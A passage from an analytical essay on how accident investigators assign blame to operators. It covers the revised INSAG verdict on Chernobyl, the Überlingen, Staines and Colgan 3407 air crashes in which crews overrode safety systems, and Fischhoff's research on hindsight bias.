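The 700 MW rule that the operators were accused of breaking did not exist. INSAG had based this charge on what Soviet experts said in conversation during the week after the Vienna meeting, and by 1992 it accepted that it should not have given the charge so much weight. INSAG also became less sure that an operator had caused reactor power to fall to 30 MW. The Soviet commission wrote in one place that the control engineer had been too slow to correct an imbalance, and in another that it did not know the cause.

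Only the charge about the margin survived as both a real violation and a cause. It is a serious charge, but the crew had no gauge for the margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements, and became unreliable during the test. No alarm sounded if the margin fell too low. INSAG thought the operator probably knew the margin was falling but not how low it was. The operators believed they needed the margin to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

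The staff had less excuse for what happened the day before the accident. From about 7:00 until 13:30 on April 25, the reactor ran with a calculated reactivity margin below the equivalent of 15 control rods, when the rules required a shutdown. According to the log, the computer program had left some rods out of its total, but the commission still assumed that the staff had broken the rule deliberately. This breach didn't cause the accident, but it shows that senior people at the plant were willing to treat the limit as flexible.

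### What the designers knew

The first RBMK, at Leningrad, had an accident on November 30, 1975 that released radioactivity. The crew had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel tube, but the ministry responsible for the design then set up a group on RBMK safety. The minutes record the view that the reactor needed a faster emergency shutdown system, which the ministry did not provide. INSAG found that the staff at Chernobyl never learned the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

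In late 1983 engineers found the fault in the rods during start-up tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific supervisor of the RBMK, warned that an emergency shutdown after a fall in power could add reactivity, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed a new rod design and, until that was ready, a limit on the number of fully withdrawn rods.

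In February 1984, NIKIET, the institute that had designed the reactor, wrote to the plants that it intended to allow no more than 150 rods to be fully withdrawn and to keep the others at least half a meter into the core. Nobody put these limits into the operating instructions. According to INSAG, people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

NIKIET's limit might not have been enough to prevent the accident. The Soviet commission calculated that operators could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods, even lower than on the night of the accident. This weakens any simple explanation based on an ignored letter. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the engineer Bert Dunn had worked out a rule that would have stopped the operators, whereas the RBMK's designers had noticed the danger without working out how large it was. They did know, however, that the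 emergency shutdown could briefly increase reactivity instead of reducing it, and they left this uncorrected for more than two years.

Economics and the need to supply electricity also influenced the design. In its technical documents, NIKIET rejected the usual practice of quickly inserting all or some of the rods after an emergency signal, because RBMK plants would supply a large share of their grids' power. It preferred a controlled reduction in power and reserved complete shutdown, in which all the rods are dropped, for a total loss of power at the plant. The commission criticized the designers for judging the emergency system by how well it served the grid.

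### The account given in Vienna

Soviet experts had identified the rods as a likely cause within days of the accident. V. P. Volkov, who headed a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, told his director on May 1 that the fault lay in the core's design and not in the staff's actions. He wrote to the country's leaders on May 9. The institute then examined 13 possible explanations and found that only the one involving the rods fitted the data. At the end of May, a group from the Ministry of Power also blamed the rods, along with the void coefficient and the low margin.

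At two meetings in June, a council chaired by the institute's director reduced all this to staff errors. *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), the main Soviet document for Vienna, drew on a government commission's findings and attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of violations by the operators. A Kurchatov Institute report approved after the Vienna meeting used almost the same sentence but added that deficiencies in the reactor and its rods had emerged during those violations.

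It isn't certain who decided to leave the rods out. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, told Nuclear Engineering International that the Communist Party's leadership had received a fairly objective account in the summer of 1986. He assumes that managers of the ministry responsible for the RBMK then persuaded the government to conceal the true causes from the outside world, to protect the reputation of the Soviet nuclear industry. He has no document to prove it, and he says he still doesn't understand why the people who first knew the facts presented a different version. The Kurchatov Institute had a conflict of interest, because it had supervised the design and, according to Steinberg, also prepared the report for Vienna.

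INSAG was a victim of this but also made a mistake of its own. It had no copy of the procedures that the operators were supposed to have broken, so it could not check whether the rules existed or made sense. It knew that other explanations were possible. It later admitted that its members had found the Soviet explanation plausible and made no attempt to produce alternatives. (INSAG-1 did warn that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.)

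Foreign analysts began to doubt the Soviet account when they tried to reproduce the accident on computers. Some had to add another source of reactivity to make the power rise as fast as the Soviet scientists had described. They suggested that the rods were this source, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

### Steinberg's commission

Steinberg had overseen the restart of Chernobyl's surviving reactors and then joined the Soviet nuclear regulator. In 1989 he told its chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that he and his colleagues had evidence against the Vienna account. An inspector at the regulator had also concluded that the designers had broken the safety rules. Malyshev warned Steinberg that an investigation could have serious political consequences and that its evidence would have to be beyond reproach. He then made him chairman of a commission, which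 began work in February 1990 and reported the following year.

NIKIET and the managers of the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the data from the reactor's instruments. The commission got the data from the Supreme Court, which kept the papers from the criminal investigation in a separate room because they were radioactive. Many specialists at the institutes helped the commission despite their managers, and Steinberg says most of the important studies came from people inside the ministry that had built the RBMK.

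The commission looked for rules that the operators had broken, but it also checked the design against the safety regulations in force when the Soviet authorities approved it. It found that the design breached nine articles of the main nuclear safety code. One article required designers to prove that a reactor would be safe if a rise in power could increase its reactivity. They had not done so, and had no calculations of this effect below half power. Another of the nine required the emergency system to stop the chain reaction automatically, quickly and reliably.

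The commission also considered whether the operators were unusual, but psychologists who had compared them with staff at other Soviet plants found them fairly typical. More important, the commission described how a crew could have reached a similar state without breaking any rule. If a reactor at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods automatically reduced its power, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods within about an hour. The rules then required a shutdown, which might have caused the same kind of accident.

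This is some of the best evidence in the case, because it concerns what would have happened to other operators, not how sensible these ones were. It is a calculation, though, and nobody has tested it on an unmodified RBMK. The commission was also not neutral. Its chairman came from the plant, and a regulator had obvious reasons to criticize a ministry that had long escaped its control. But in 1991 a separate working group accepted that the emergency system was too slow and could add reactivity when the margin was too low, even though the group included the heads of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute, who had every reason not to admit this.

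In his interview, Steinberg goes further than he did in his commission's report and now says that nobody had disabled any of the automatic systems. The commission had found that the operators disconnected the emergency cooling completely and blocked the turbine protection. It also listed four violations by the staff. In the report's opening summary, the commission said that the staff's errors started the accident and the design made it disastrous, but later in the report it listed the emergency shutdown as the initiating event.

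Some uncertainty about the physics remains. In 1990 NIKIET calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and concluded that something else, such as a pump failure, must have contributed. The commission replied that NIKIET's results changed greatly with small changes in the starting data, and that nobody had produced good evidence for another cause. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive but would not say for certain what had started the surge.

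### Repairs to the other reactors

The Soviet authorities announced the first changes to the remaining RBMKs less than six weeks after the accident, when they were about to blame the operators in Vienna. By 1992 they had told INSAG of a long list:

- They put up to 90 fixed absorbers into each core and used more highly enriched fuel, to reduce the void coefficient.
- They replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12.
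- They added a separate emergency system of 24 rods that could remove more than 2β of reactivity in less than two and a half seconds.
- They raised the normal margin to between 43 and 48 rods, set the shutdown limit at 30, and displayed the margin in the control room.
- They prohibited steady operation below 700 MW and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

The commission argued that these measures did not fit an official version that blamed only the staff. This inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because a careful engineer would make a reactor more tolerant of mistakes even if the mistakes had been inexcusable. The new rods are better evidence than the two keys, because they corrected a flaw that no operator had caused. The 700 MW limit also supports the commission's argument, because the authorities introduced this rule only after the accident in which the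 operators had supposedly broken it.

### What INSAG did not withdraw

INSAG did not clear the operators. It still regarded the human factor as a major element in the accident, called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", and said it was not retracting INSAG-1, whose other conclusions stood. It used its harshest word, "reprehensible", for both the designers' failure to correct a known fault and the operators' decision to change the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was in a very different condition from the one they had planned.

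INSAG's argument about the test doesn't depend on the missing 700 MW rule. The power had fallen almost to nothing, xenon was building up, and the crew had pulled out most of the rods to recover. INSAG argued that when a test departs from its plan, the staff should stop and have someone evaluate any change before they continue. It added that any responsible crew should have known not to withdraw nearly all the rods, because even rods without the fault would then have been slow to work.

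This is a fair judgment of blame. Even without knowing about the graphite, the operators could have realized that they were improvising with a reactor in an unfamiliar state, and the test was not urgent enough to justify that. Some of the blame belongs to the plant's managers, since the operators worked under a bonus system that rewarded production over safety, and the regulations did not require outside experts to approve the test.

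INSAG could be right that the operators should have stopped the test, but the claim that their failure to stop caused the accident is much weaker, because stopping might also have destroyed the reactor. Stopping the test would normally have meant shutting down the reactor. The commission thought that an emergency shutdown from about 00:30 would have damaged the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. The power had fallen at 00:28, so if the commission was right, the crew had perhaps two minutes in which stopping would have saved them. After that, either stopping or continuing could have ended in disaster. A gentler shutdown might have worked better, but the operators had no reason to think they needed one.

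### Dyatlov's reply

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the test program and was in the control room that night, rejected even this reduced verdict. In Nuclear Engineering International in September 1995, he argued that the design alone was to blame. He had suffered severe burns and a large dose of radiation, and a Soviet court had convicted him over the accident. He spent almost four years in prison before the authorities released him because of his health. He had a strong personal interest in blaming the design, but he also knew the reactor well and made several admissions that did not help his case.

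He agreed that the operators had failed to notice the margin falling to eight rods. The rules let them go down to 15, so in his view they had seven rods "on their conscience". He then calculated what those seven had contributed:

- A change of 25 rods in the margin altered the reactivity that the loss of water could add by about 0.5 percentage points.
- Seven rods would therefore alter it by 7/25 of that, or 0.14 points.
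- The total effect was already between 2.5 and 3 points.

On these figures, the operators were responsible for about 5% of the void effect, and the reactor would have been dangerous even without their contribution. This is good evidence that the crew did not create the positive void coefficient, but it leaves out the rods, which caused the explosion in Dyatlov's account. According to the commission, as the margin fell from 15 rods to seven, an emergency shutdown went from slightly reducing reactivity in its first seconds to increasing it. The missing rods therefore probably mattered much more than one would think from his figure of 5%.

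Dyatlov had a stronger argument about what the operators could have known. No alarm had warned them about the state of the core, and he asked whether they were supposed to discover it "by smell, or touch". He also said that operators had sometimes seen signals of high power just after earlier emergency shutdowns and dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them, but he believed the surges were real. Volkov had already complained that the Ministry of Power ignored such signals. The hot discharge pipe at Three Mile Island had similarly become familiar before anyone understood it.

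Dyatlov's account of the test helps him less than he seems to think. INSAG believed that the crew settled for 200 MW because they could not reach 700. Dyatlov says that they could have, but he decided that 200 was enough. He had originally chosen 700 to test some large steam valves beforehand, not as a safety limit. That answers the charge that he ignored a warning, but it makes the change to the test more clearly his own decision, and he had no analysis to show that 200 MW was safe.

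He also insisted that the operator pressed the shutdown button calmly, because the work was finished. Steinberg says the same, although his commission could not establish why the operator pressed it. If they are right, the operators were simply trying to turn the reactor off, not reacting to a surge that had already begun.

### A poor example of an override

Chernobyl is a poor example of operators disabling safety systems that would have saved them, though it is often cited as one alongside Three Mile Island. The crew did override automatic protections, but INSAG found that the emergency cooling would not have helped and that the turbine-shutdown protection might have changed only the time of the explosion. The steam-drum protection that could shut down the reactor remained in service. The most important violation was of the reactivity margin, a written limit that no automatic system enforced.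 The emergency shutdown was the one safety system that decided the outcome, and it failed when the operators used it as its designers intended.

The case is better evidence about verdicts. INSAG moved the main emphasis from the staff to the design after it received more information. This revision is hard to dismiss as politically convenient because INSAG had to correct its own published work. But the first verdict went wrong largely because Soviet officials withheld what they knew. The usual complaint against operator-error verdicts is instead that honest investigators stop too early, perhaps because knowing the outcome distorts their judgment. INSAG's failure to look for other explanations supports that complaint, but the concealment would have made a correct verdict difficult for anyone.

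Chernobyl also does not show that people are less reliable than automatic systems. Steinberg's commission found that many of the designers' mistakes involved giving operators jobs that a machine should have done. For example, when the water level in the steam drums fell, operators had to change the protection settings by hand, because an automatic change would have shut down the reactor too often. The commission attributed this to the designers' "deep faith in the operator's complete reliability".

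## Air accidents in which crews overrode a correct safety system

Three air accidents are better examples than Chernobyl of people overriding a system that was right. Near Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a crew descended despite a collision-avoidance alert to climb. At Staines, west of London, in 1972, someone in the cockpit disabled a device that was lowering the nose to prevent a stall. Near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, a captain pulled back on the controls against a similar device until his aircraft went out of control. Everyone on board the aircraft involved died. Investigators listed the override among the causes of each accident, but the critics' objection to operator-error verdicts fits some of these cases better than others.

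### Überlingen, 2002

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to predict collisions. At high altitude, it sounds a "traffic, traffic" alert about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate the instructions so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The system cannot fly the maneuver itself, and its calculations allow the pilot five seconds to begin it.

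On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, was at 36,000 feet on its way to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was at the same height on a course that crossed the Tupolev's at a right angle. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Counting back from the collision:

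- At 50 seconds, TCAS called "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. The Tupolev's crew had already been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute.
- At 43 seconds, the controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly by 1,000 feet because of crossing traffic.
- At 36 seconds, as he finished speaking and the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed at once.
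- At 33 seconds, the Tupolev's copilot said, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his instruction. He then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.
- At 13 seconds, the Boeing's pilots reported that they were descending on TCAS's orders. Another aircraft was calling at the same time, and the controller did not take in their message.
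- At 8 seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot pointed this out too.

Either the controller's instruction or TCAS would have prevented the collision on its own. The BFU thought that the instruction, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. The real gap would have been somewhat smaller, because that figure includes a faster descent that TCAS commanded only when the conflict persisted. Only the combination in which both aircraft descended was dangerous, out of the four possible if the Boeing stayed level or descended and the Tupolev climbed or descended.

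The Tupolev's commander could hardly have recognized this unless he knew that TCAS gives the two crews opposite orders. The BFU suggested, as one reason for his decision, that he did not know the system well enough to realize that it did so. TCAS could also reverse both commands if a crew disobeyed, but to prevent frequent reversals, its designers allowed this only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse the commands.

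### Which instruction to obey

The Tupolev operator's manual supported following either TCAS or the controller. One passage prohibited any maneuver opposite to a TCAS command. Other passages called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions, described TCAS as an additional instrument, and listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide, which both airlines used in training, told pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's clearance, but also described it as a "backup" to air traffic control. A reader could easily take "backup" to mean that TCAS mattered only when the controller was absent.

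ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had not settled the matter either. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgment in a traffic conflict. It clearly warned against maneuvering opposite to a TCAS command, but the warning was in an annex consisting mainly of technical specifications. European regulators had published guidance telling pilots to follow TCAS in exactly this situation, but it had no legal force for a Russian or Bahraini operator.

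The best evidence against the Tupolev's crew is that their own manual unambiguously banned maneuvers opposite to a TCAS command, and they made one. But they had begun to descend before they heard "climb", so obeying TCAS meant reversing a maneuver that a controller had just ordered urgently, and then repeated. Their training had not prepared them for that. They had studied TCAS in a classroom and practiced with the equipment in a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and in the first half of 2002 one of the two pilots at the controls had made only 12 flights abroad in TCAS-equipped aircraft, and the other only four. According to their airline, neither had ever received a TCAS command in flight.

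Better training of the usual kind might not have been enough. The Boeing's pilots had practiced TCAS maneuvers in a simulator, but their exercises, which the BFU considered typical of the industry, never included a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. They responded correctly on the night of the accident, but they had received no conflicting instruction to climb.

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the conflict and spoke up twice. He had no official function on that flight because the instructor had taken his place, and he was sitting behind the pilots. The BFU thought that the commander's authority discouraged further discussion. The commander had the information he needed for the right decision and can fairly be criticized for dismissing it in a few words. But he had about half a minute to decide, and he and the controller appeared to agree about the danger.

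A near-collision in Japan had already shown that other crews might make the same choice. On January 31, 2001, a controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS ordered that aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The first captain followed the controller, the second followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. The crews saw each other in daylight and avoided a collision, but the violent maneuver injured about 100 people. Because the captain who followed the controller flew for a major Japanese airline, it is hard to attribute the Tupolev crew's choice to something peculiar about Russian training. ICAO did not make the priority of TCAS explicit in its rules until after Überlingen, which happened seventeen months after the near-collision.

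Two cases cannot show what most crews would do, but the Japanese one does show that the mistake was foreseeable.

### The controller in Zurich

The controller should have noticed the conflict earlier. To keep the required distance between the aircraft, he would have had to tell the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier than he did. The BFU believed he could have handled that night's three aircraft safely but misjudged his priorities.

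His employer had made it easy to do so. One of the two controllers on duty had gone to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance, a practice managers had known about and tolerated for years. The remaining controller was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies and radar screens set to different scales. Technicians had also switched off the main telephone system. When a delayed Airbus approached the nearby airport at Friedrichshafen, he spent time trying to call the tower there on a faulty backup line.

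The technicians had also put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed a visual warning of aircraft getting too close. With that warning, the controller would have had about two and a half minutes, enough to separate the aircraft before TCAS became involved. Nobody had told him it was missing, and the written instructions for the night's work, which he had not read, did not mention it. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose warning worked, saw the danger and tried 11 times to call him on the direct line.

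Earlier incidents had suggested that working alone was risky. In May 2001 the same controller had let two aircraft get too close while handling his sector alone. Two other incidents had led Swiss investigators and regulators to question the use of single controllers in Zurich during the day. Written conditions covered that daytime work but not the night practice, whose risks nobody had formally assessed.

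### The verdict and the convictions

The BFU identified both immediate and systemic causes. The immediate causes were that the controllers noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. The systemic causes were that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, that management did not keep the Zurich workstations staffed at night, and that it had long tolerated one controller working alone.

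News articles described the BFU's report on the Ueberlingen collision very differently. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* attributed the accident primarily to human error. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* noted that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, received the widest criticism and accepted it. Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who read only the first would not have guessed how much the BFU had found wrong with Skyguide.

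In its official report, the BFU kept cause separate from blame. It named the commander's decision as an immediate cause, but also wrote that one could understand why he thought it correct. The BFU thus came close to the new view's principle of local rationality while keeping its causal claim.

On February 24, 2004, about three months before the report was published, a man who had lost his family in the collision killed the controller at his home near Zurich, according to Aviation Safety Network. In September 2007, a Swiss court took a broader view of responsibility and convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. It gave three managers suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth defendant and acquitted four others. The managers had had years to change the night shift, far longer than the roughly four minutes the controller had between the Boeing's arrival at 36,000 feet and his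 last useful chance to act.

### Staines, 1972

On June 18, 1972, a British European Airways Trident crashed two and a half minutes after starting its take-off from Heathrow, killing all 118 people on board. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots usually recover by lowering the nose. The Trident had a stick shaker, which warned the pilots by vibrating the control column, and a stick pusher, which then forced the column forward. The crew had a lever to disable the pusher in case it malfunctioned.

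The Trident could enter a deep stall, which is more dangerous than an ordinary stall. Its tail sat high behind the wing, where disturbed air from a stalled wing could reach it and leave the pilots unable to push the nose down.

As the Trident climbed, someone retracted the droops, movable sections at the front of the wing that let the aircraft fly slowly. It was about 60 knots too slow to fly without them. The system correctly pushed the nose down. The autopilot disconnected, but the tail remained set for the earlier configuration, so the nose came up again after each push. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the second push came 124 seconds after the start of the take-off and the third at 127. At 128 seconds someone pulled the lever that disabled the system. The nose rose sharply, the Trident entered a deep stall, and it hit the ground 22 seconds later.

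The National Archives holds a photograph of the lever from the wreckage, still in the "pulled" position. The aircraft had no cockpit voice recorder, so there is no direct evidence of who pulled it or why.

The explanation most favorable to the crew is that they thought the pusher was malfunctioning. Some pilots believed the Trident's stall-protection system was prone to operating when it should not, and even a pilot who trusted it might have been suspicious on this flight. When an aircraft slows gradually, the shaker operates well before the pusher. But when the droops retract at low speed, the wing suddenly needs much more speed to fly, and the two can operate almost together. The crew had not noticed that the droops were in, so they would have felt a violent push with little warning, and then two more.

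The *Report of the Public Inquiry into the causes and circumstances* (1973) accepted part of this explanation. One underlying cause it listed was that the crew did not know that a shake and a push could come almost simultaneously, or what that would probably mean. But it did not list the system's reputation as a cause. Investigators had found one of the system's valves slightly out of position, which could have lit a warning light, but the inquiry concluded that the valve had no significant effect.

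This seems a reasonable place to stop, since nobody could find out what the crew believed. If they suspected a false alarm, the airspeed indicator and the droop lever would have shown them it was real, but they had perhaps 12 seconds to look, in cloud, during a demanding phase of the flight. A pilot who mistrusts a device that is pushing his aircraft toward the ground has a strong reason to turn it off before checking. But it is equally possible that nobody considered whether the alarm was reliable and someone grabbed a lever in a panic. The critics' argument depends on the crew having mistrusted the device, which the critics can't show.

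Their case about the droops is better. The flap and droop levers were next to each other, and the inquiry thought that Captain Key, who had a serious heart condition, had mistaken the droops for the flaps when he retracted them or ordered them retracted. Fitts and Jones had studied similar confusion between cockpit handles 25 years earlier. In 1968 a captain leaving Paris in another of the airline's Tridents had also retracted the droops too early, but his copilot noticed and extended them again. The Trident had no mechanism to prevent a pilot from retracting the droops at a dangerously low speed, and the inquiry listed this as an underlying cause.

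When the minister summarized the verdict for the House of Commons, the organization largely disappeared from it. According to Hansard (1973), Parliament's official record, he said that six of the seven underlying causes concerned "human factors" rather than mechanical deficiencies, and that the inquiry had found no fault with the aircraft. Three of those six were gaps in the crew's training and knowledge:

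- They had no training in how to recognize that a colleague was becoming incapacitated without collapsing.
- They apparently did not know that retracting the droops could itself cause a stall.
- They did not know that the shake and the push could come together.

The airline could have corrected all of these. A fourth cause, one copilot's inexperience, came partly from how the airline put crews together. Only the captain's heart condition and the other copilot's distraction were mainly about the people in the cockpit, though medical checks had missed the heart condition. The minister sorted the causes into human and mechanical ones, which left no category for organizational causes.

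### Colgan Air 3407, 2009

The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 is the hardest of these accidents for the critics to explain. On the night of February 12, 2009, the Bombardier Q400 was approaching Buffalo with 49 people on board and the captain flying. The crew lowered the landing gear and reduced power, and the aircraft lost 50 knots in 21 seconds, according to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) presentation. At 131 knots the stick shaker came on and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled the nose up to 19 degrees, and the aircraft stalled. The stick pusher activated three times, and he pulled against it each time. The aircraft crashed into a house, killing everyone on board and one person in the house.

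No controller had told the captain to climb, and no rule required him to pull back on the control column. His display also showed the low speed. According to an NTSB letter, a red and black bar marked the speeds at which the stick shaker would operate. The Board found no evidence of a fault in the aircraft before impact, and only a minimal loss of performance from ice (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022).

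The shaker did come on early. Albright (2015), an experienced pilot, puts the aircraft about 20 knots above its stalling speed when the shaker began. During the climb, the captain had turned a switch that raised the warning speed to allow for ice on the wings. The crew later prepared to land at speeds meant for wings without ice, so slowing to those speeds would set off the shaker.

On that figure, one can work out how the captain's pull caused the stall. An aircraft's stalling speed rises with the square root of the load on its wings:

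- In level flight, the wings would have stalled at about 131 − 20 = 111 knots.
- At 131 knots, they would stall if the load rose to (131/111)² of normal, or about 1.4 times.
- A pilot creates that load by pulling back hard.

The shaker had therefore warned him with plenty of margin left, which he then used up. If he had held the nose where it was and added power, he would probably have recovered.

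### Training, fatigue and the airline

The airline had made the warning more likely. According to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*, the Board listed Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing and managing approach speeds in icing conditions as a contributing factor. The NTSB's full report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), includes an interview with another Colgan crew whose stick shaker had gone off near Burlington, Vermont, so unexpected warnings were not unique to flight 3407. But the Burlington crew survived, and while the procedures explain why the shaker came on, they don't explain why flight 3407's captain pulled back on the controls.

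Gaps in training partly explain what happened next. According to AIN (2010), the Board believed that airline training did not fully prepare the crew for a stall in the Q400 or teach recovery from a fully developed one. The Board also cited other accidents in which pilots had responded wrongly to the stick pusher, and wanted airlines to teach its effects.

This excuses the captain's response to the pusher much more than his response to the shaker. He may never have felt a pusher operate, and a pilot near the ground is tempted to pull back when the column suddenly moves forward. But pilots practice responding to a stick shaker. The Board found that his first pull was inconsistent with his training and attributed it to startle and confusion. By the time the pusher operated, the aircraft was already stalling.

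The captain's first pull would have been reasonable if he believed that ice had stalled the aircraft's tail, because recovering from a tail stall involves pulling back. Colgan's pilots had seen a training film about tail stalls, so he might have thought he was in one. The Board considered this explanation and found it unlikely, which shows that investigators can test a claim of local rationality and reject it.

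Both pilots had commuted long distances to work and had not slept properly. The Board thought fatigue had probably impaired them but could not determine how much it had contributed to the crash. According to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot’s Actions Caused Colgan Crash*, its members debated whether to list fatigue among the official causes and left it out. That decision is defensible, since many tired pilots respond correctly to a stick shaker. But fatigue makes a crew more likely to miss a falling airspeed, and the airline and its regulator had more control over the conditions for rest than over a pilot's reflexes.

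AIN reports that the captain had failed four tests for pilot certificates or ratings, three of them before Colgan hired him in 2005. This suggests that his ability was part of the problem and that another captain might well have done better. A critic can also rightly call the airline's decision to put him in command an organizational failure, but the obvious remedy is to select pilots more carefully, which Dekker associates with the old view.

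The Board determined that the probable cause was the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker. Three of the four contributing factors concerned the crew: the pilots did not monitor their airspeed, they broke the rule against unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight, and the captain did not manage the flight effectively. The fourth was Colgan's speed procedures. The Board included the training gaps in its findings and recommendations but not among the listed causes.

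This verdict is sound as a causal claim. The crew's conversation is a better basis for blame than the captain's pull on the controls. His pull was a startled reflex and hardly a choice, so it makes little sense to call it rational or negligent. But the crew chose to talk during the approach, although they knew the rule against it, which exists to prevent exactly this sort of inattention. Dekker might object that "startle and confusion" is another label that stops investigators from looking further, but the Board went on to examine training, fatigue, hiring and oversight. It found several factors that made the accident more likely, but none that made the captain's response sensible.

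### How the three verdicts compare

| | Überlingen | Staines | Colgan 3407 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the signal | Clear: a spoken order to climb | Strong, but the shake and the push could come almost together | Clear: shaker and low-speed display, then pusher |
| Conflict of rules | Severe: controller against TCAS, with contradictory manuals | None known | None about how to respond |
| Earlier false alarms | No sign that they mattered | A reputation for them, with an unknown effect on this crew | None known; the warning was early, not false |
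| Training | No simulator practice with TCAS, and none anywhere in the conflict | Crew did not know what a sudden push might mean | Trained for the shaker, poorly prepared for the pusher |
| The override in the verdict | One of two immediate causes | One of five immediate causes | The probable cause |

The critique is strongest for Überlingen, although the signal there was at least as clear as in the other two cases. The crew received a clear instruction to climb from the safety system and an equally clear instruction to descend from the controller, and the rules did not plainly rank them. A crew's failure to obey a clear signal is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment until investigators know what other instructions they had. The Buffalo crew had no other instructions, which makes the captain's action much harder to defend.

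Staines falls between Überlingen and Buffalo mainly because so much about it is unknown. It would look more like Überlingen if a recording had shown the crew discussing a false alarm, and more like Buffalo if one had shown panic.

Some of the difference between the verdicts comes from their format. The BFU listed immediate and systemic causes side by side, while the American board named one probable cause and then added contributing factors. In the American format, the Überlingen verdict might have put the Tupolev crew's descent first and the contradictory rules further down. The Colgan 3407 verdict could have listed the speed procedures and stall training as systemic causes if it had followed the German format. Neither change would have required new evidence, but each would probably have produced a different headline.

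## How people and investigators arrive at the verdict

Everyone who writes or reads an accident report knows the outcome, which the operators did not know when they acted. Since the 1970s psychologists have measured how this knowledge affects judgment. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. Either bias could make an operator look worse than he was, and so could the investigator's method or the rules for compiling accident statistics.

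### Hindsight

Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments for his doctorate in Jerusalem and published them in a 1975 article. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of that article, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving Israeli students about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the campaign the British began in 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal. That passage contained facts in favor of each side. The Gurkas had only some 12,000 men, for example, but they were fighting in country that suited their raiding tactics.

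The students gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the campaign had ended, each with a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average chance of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average chance given to a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who were falsely told that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several classes of students. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In terms of odds, the effect was greatest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, which is worrying for anyone who investigates disasters.

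Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, an accident investigator who knows that a relief valve stuck open may look straight at the temperature of its discharge pipe, and find it hard to imagine that reading as one of many while a hundred alarms were going off.

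Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending, and those guesses were 8.7 points too high. This last task resembles that of an investigator, who has to work out what somebody else could have foreseen.

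Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of what they predicted. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague had students estimate the probability of various events. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred. An engineer who says after an accident that he saw it coming may therefore be sincere but wrong. Bert Dunn's memo about the pumps at Davis-Besse is better evidence than any such recollection, because he wrote it before the accident at Three Mile Island.

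Still, these effects are moderate. An 11-point increase is too small to make an unforeseeable accident seem obvious, and only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending called it certain.

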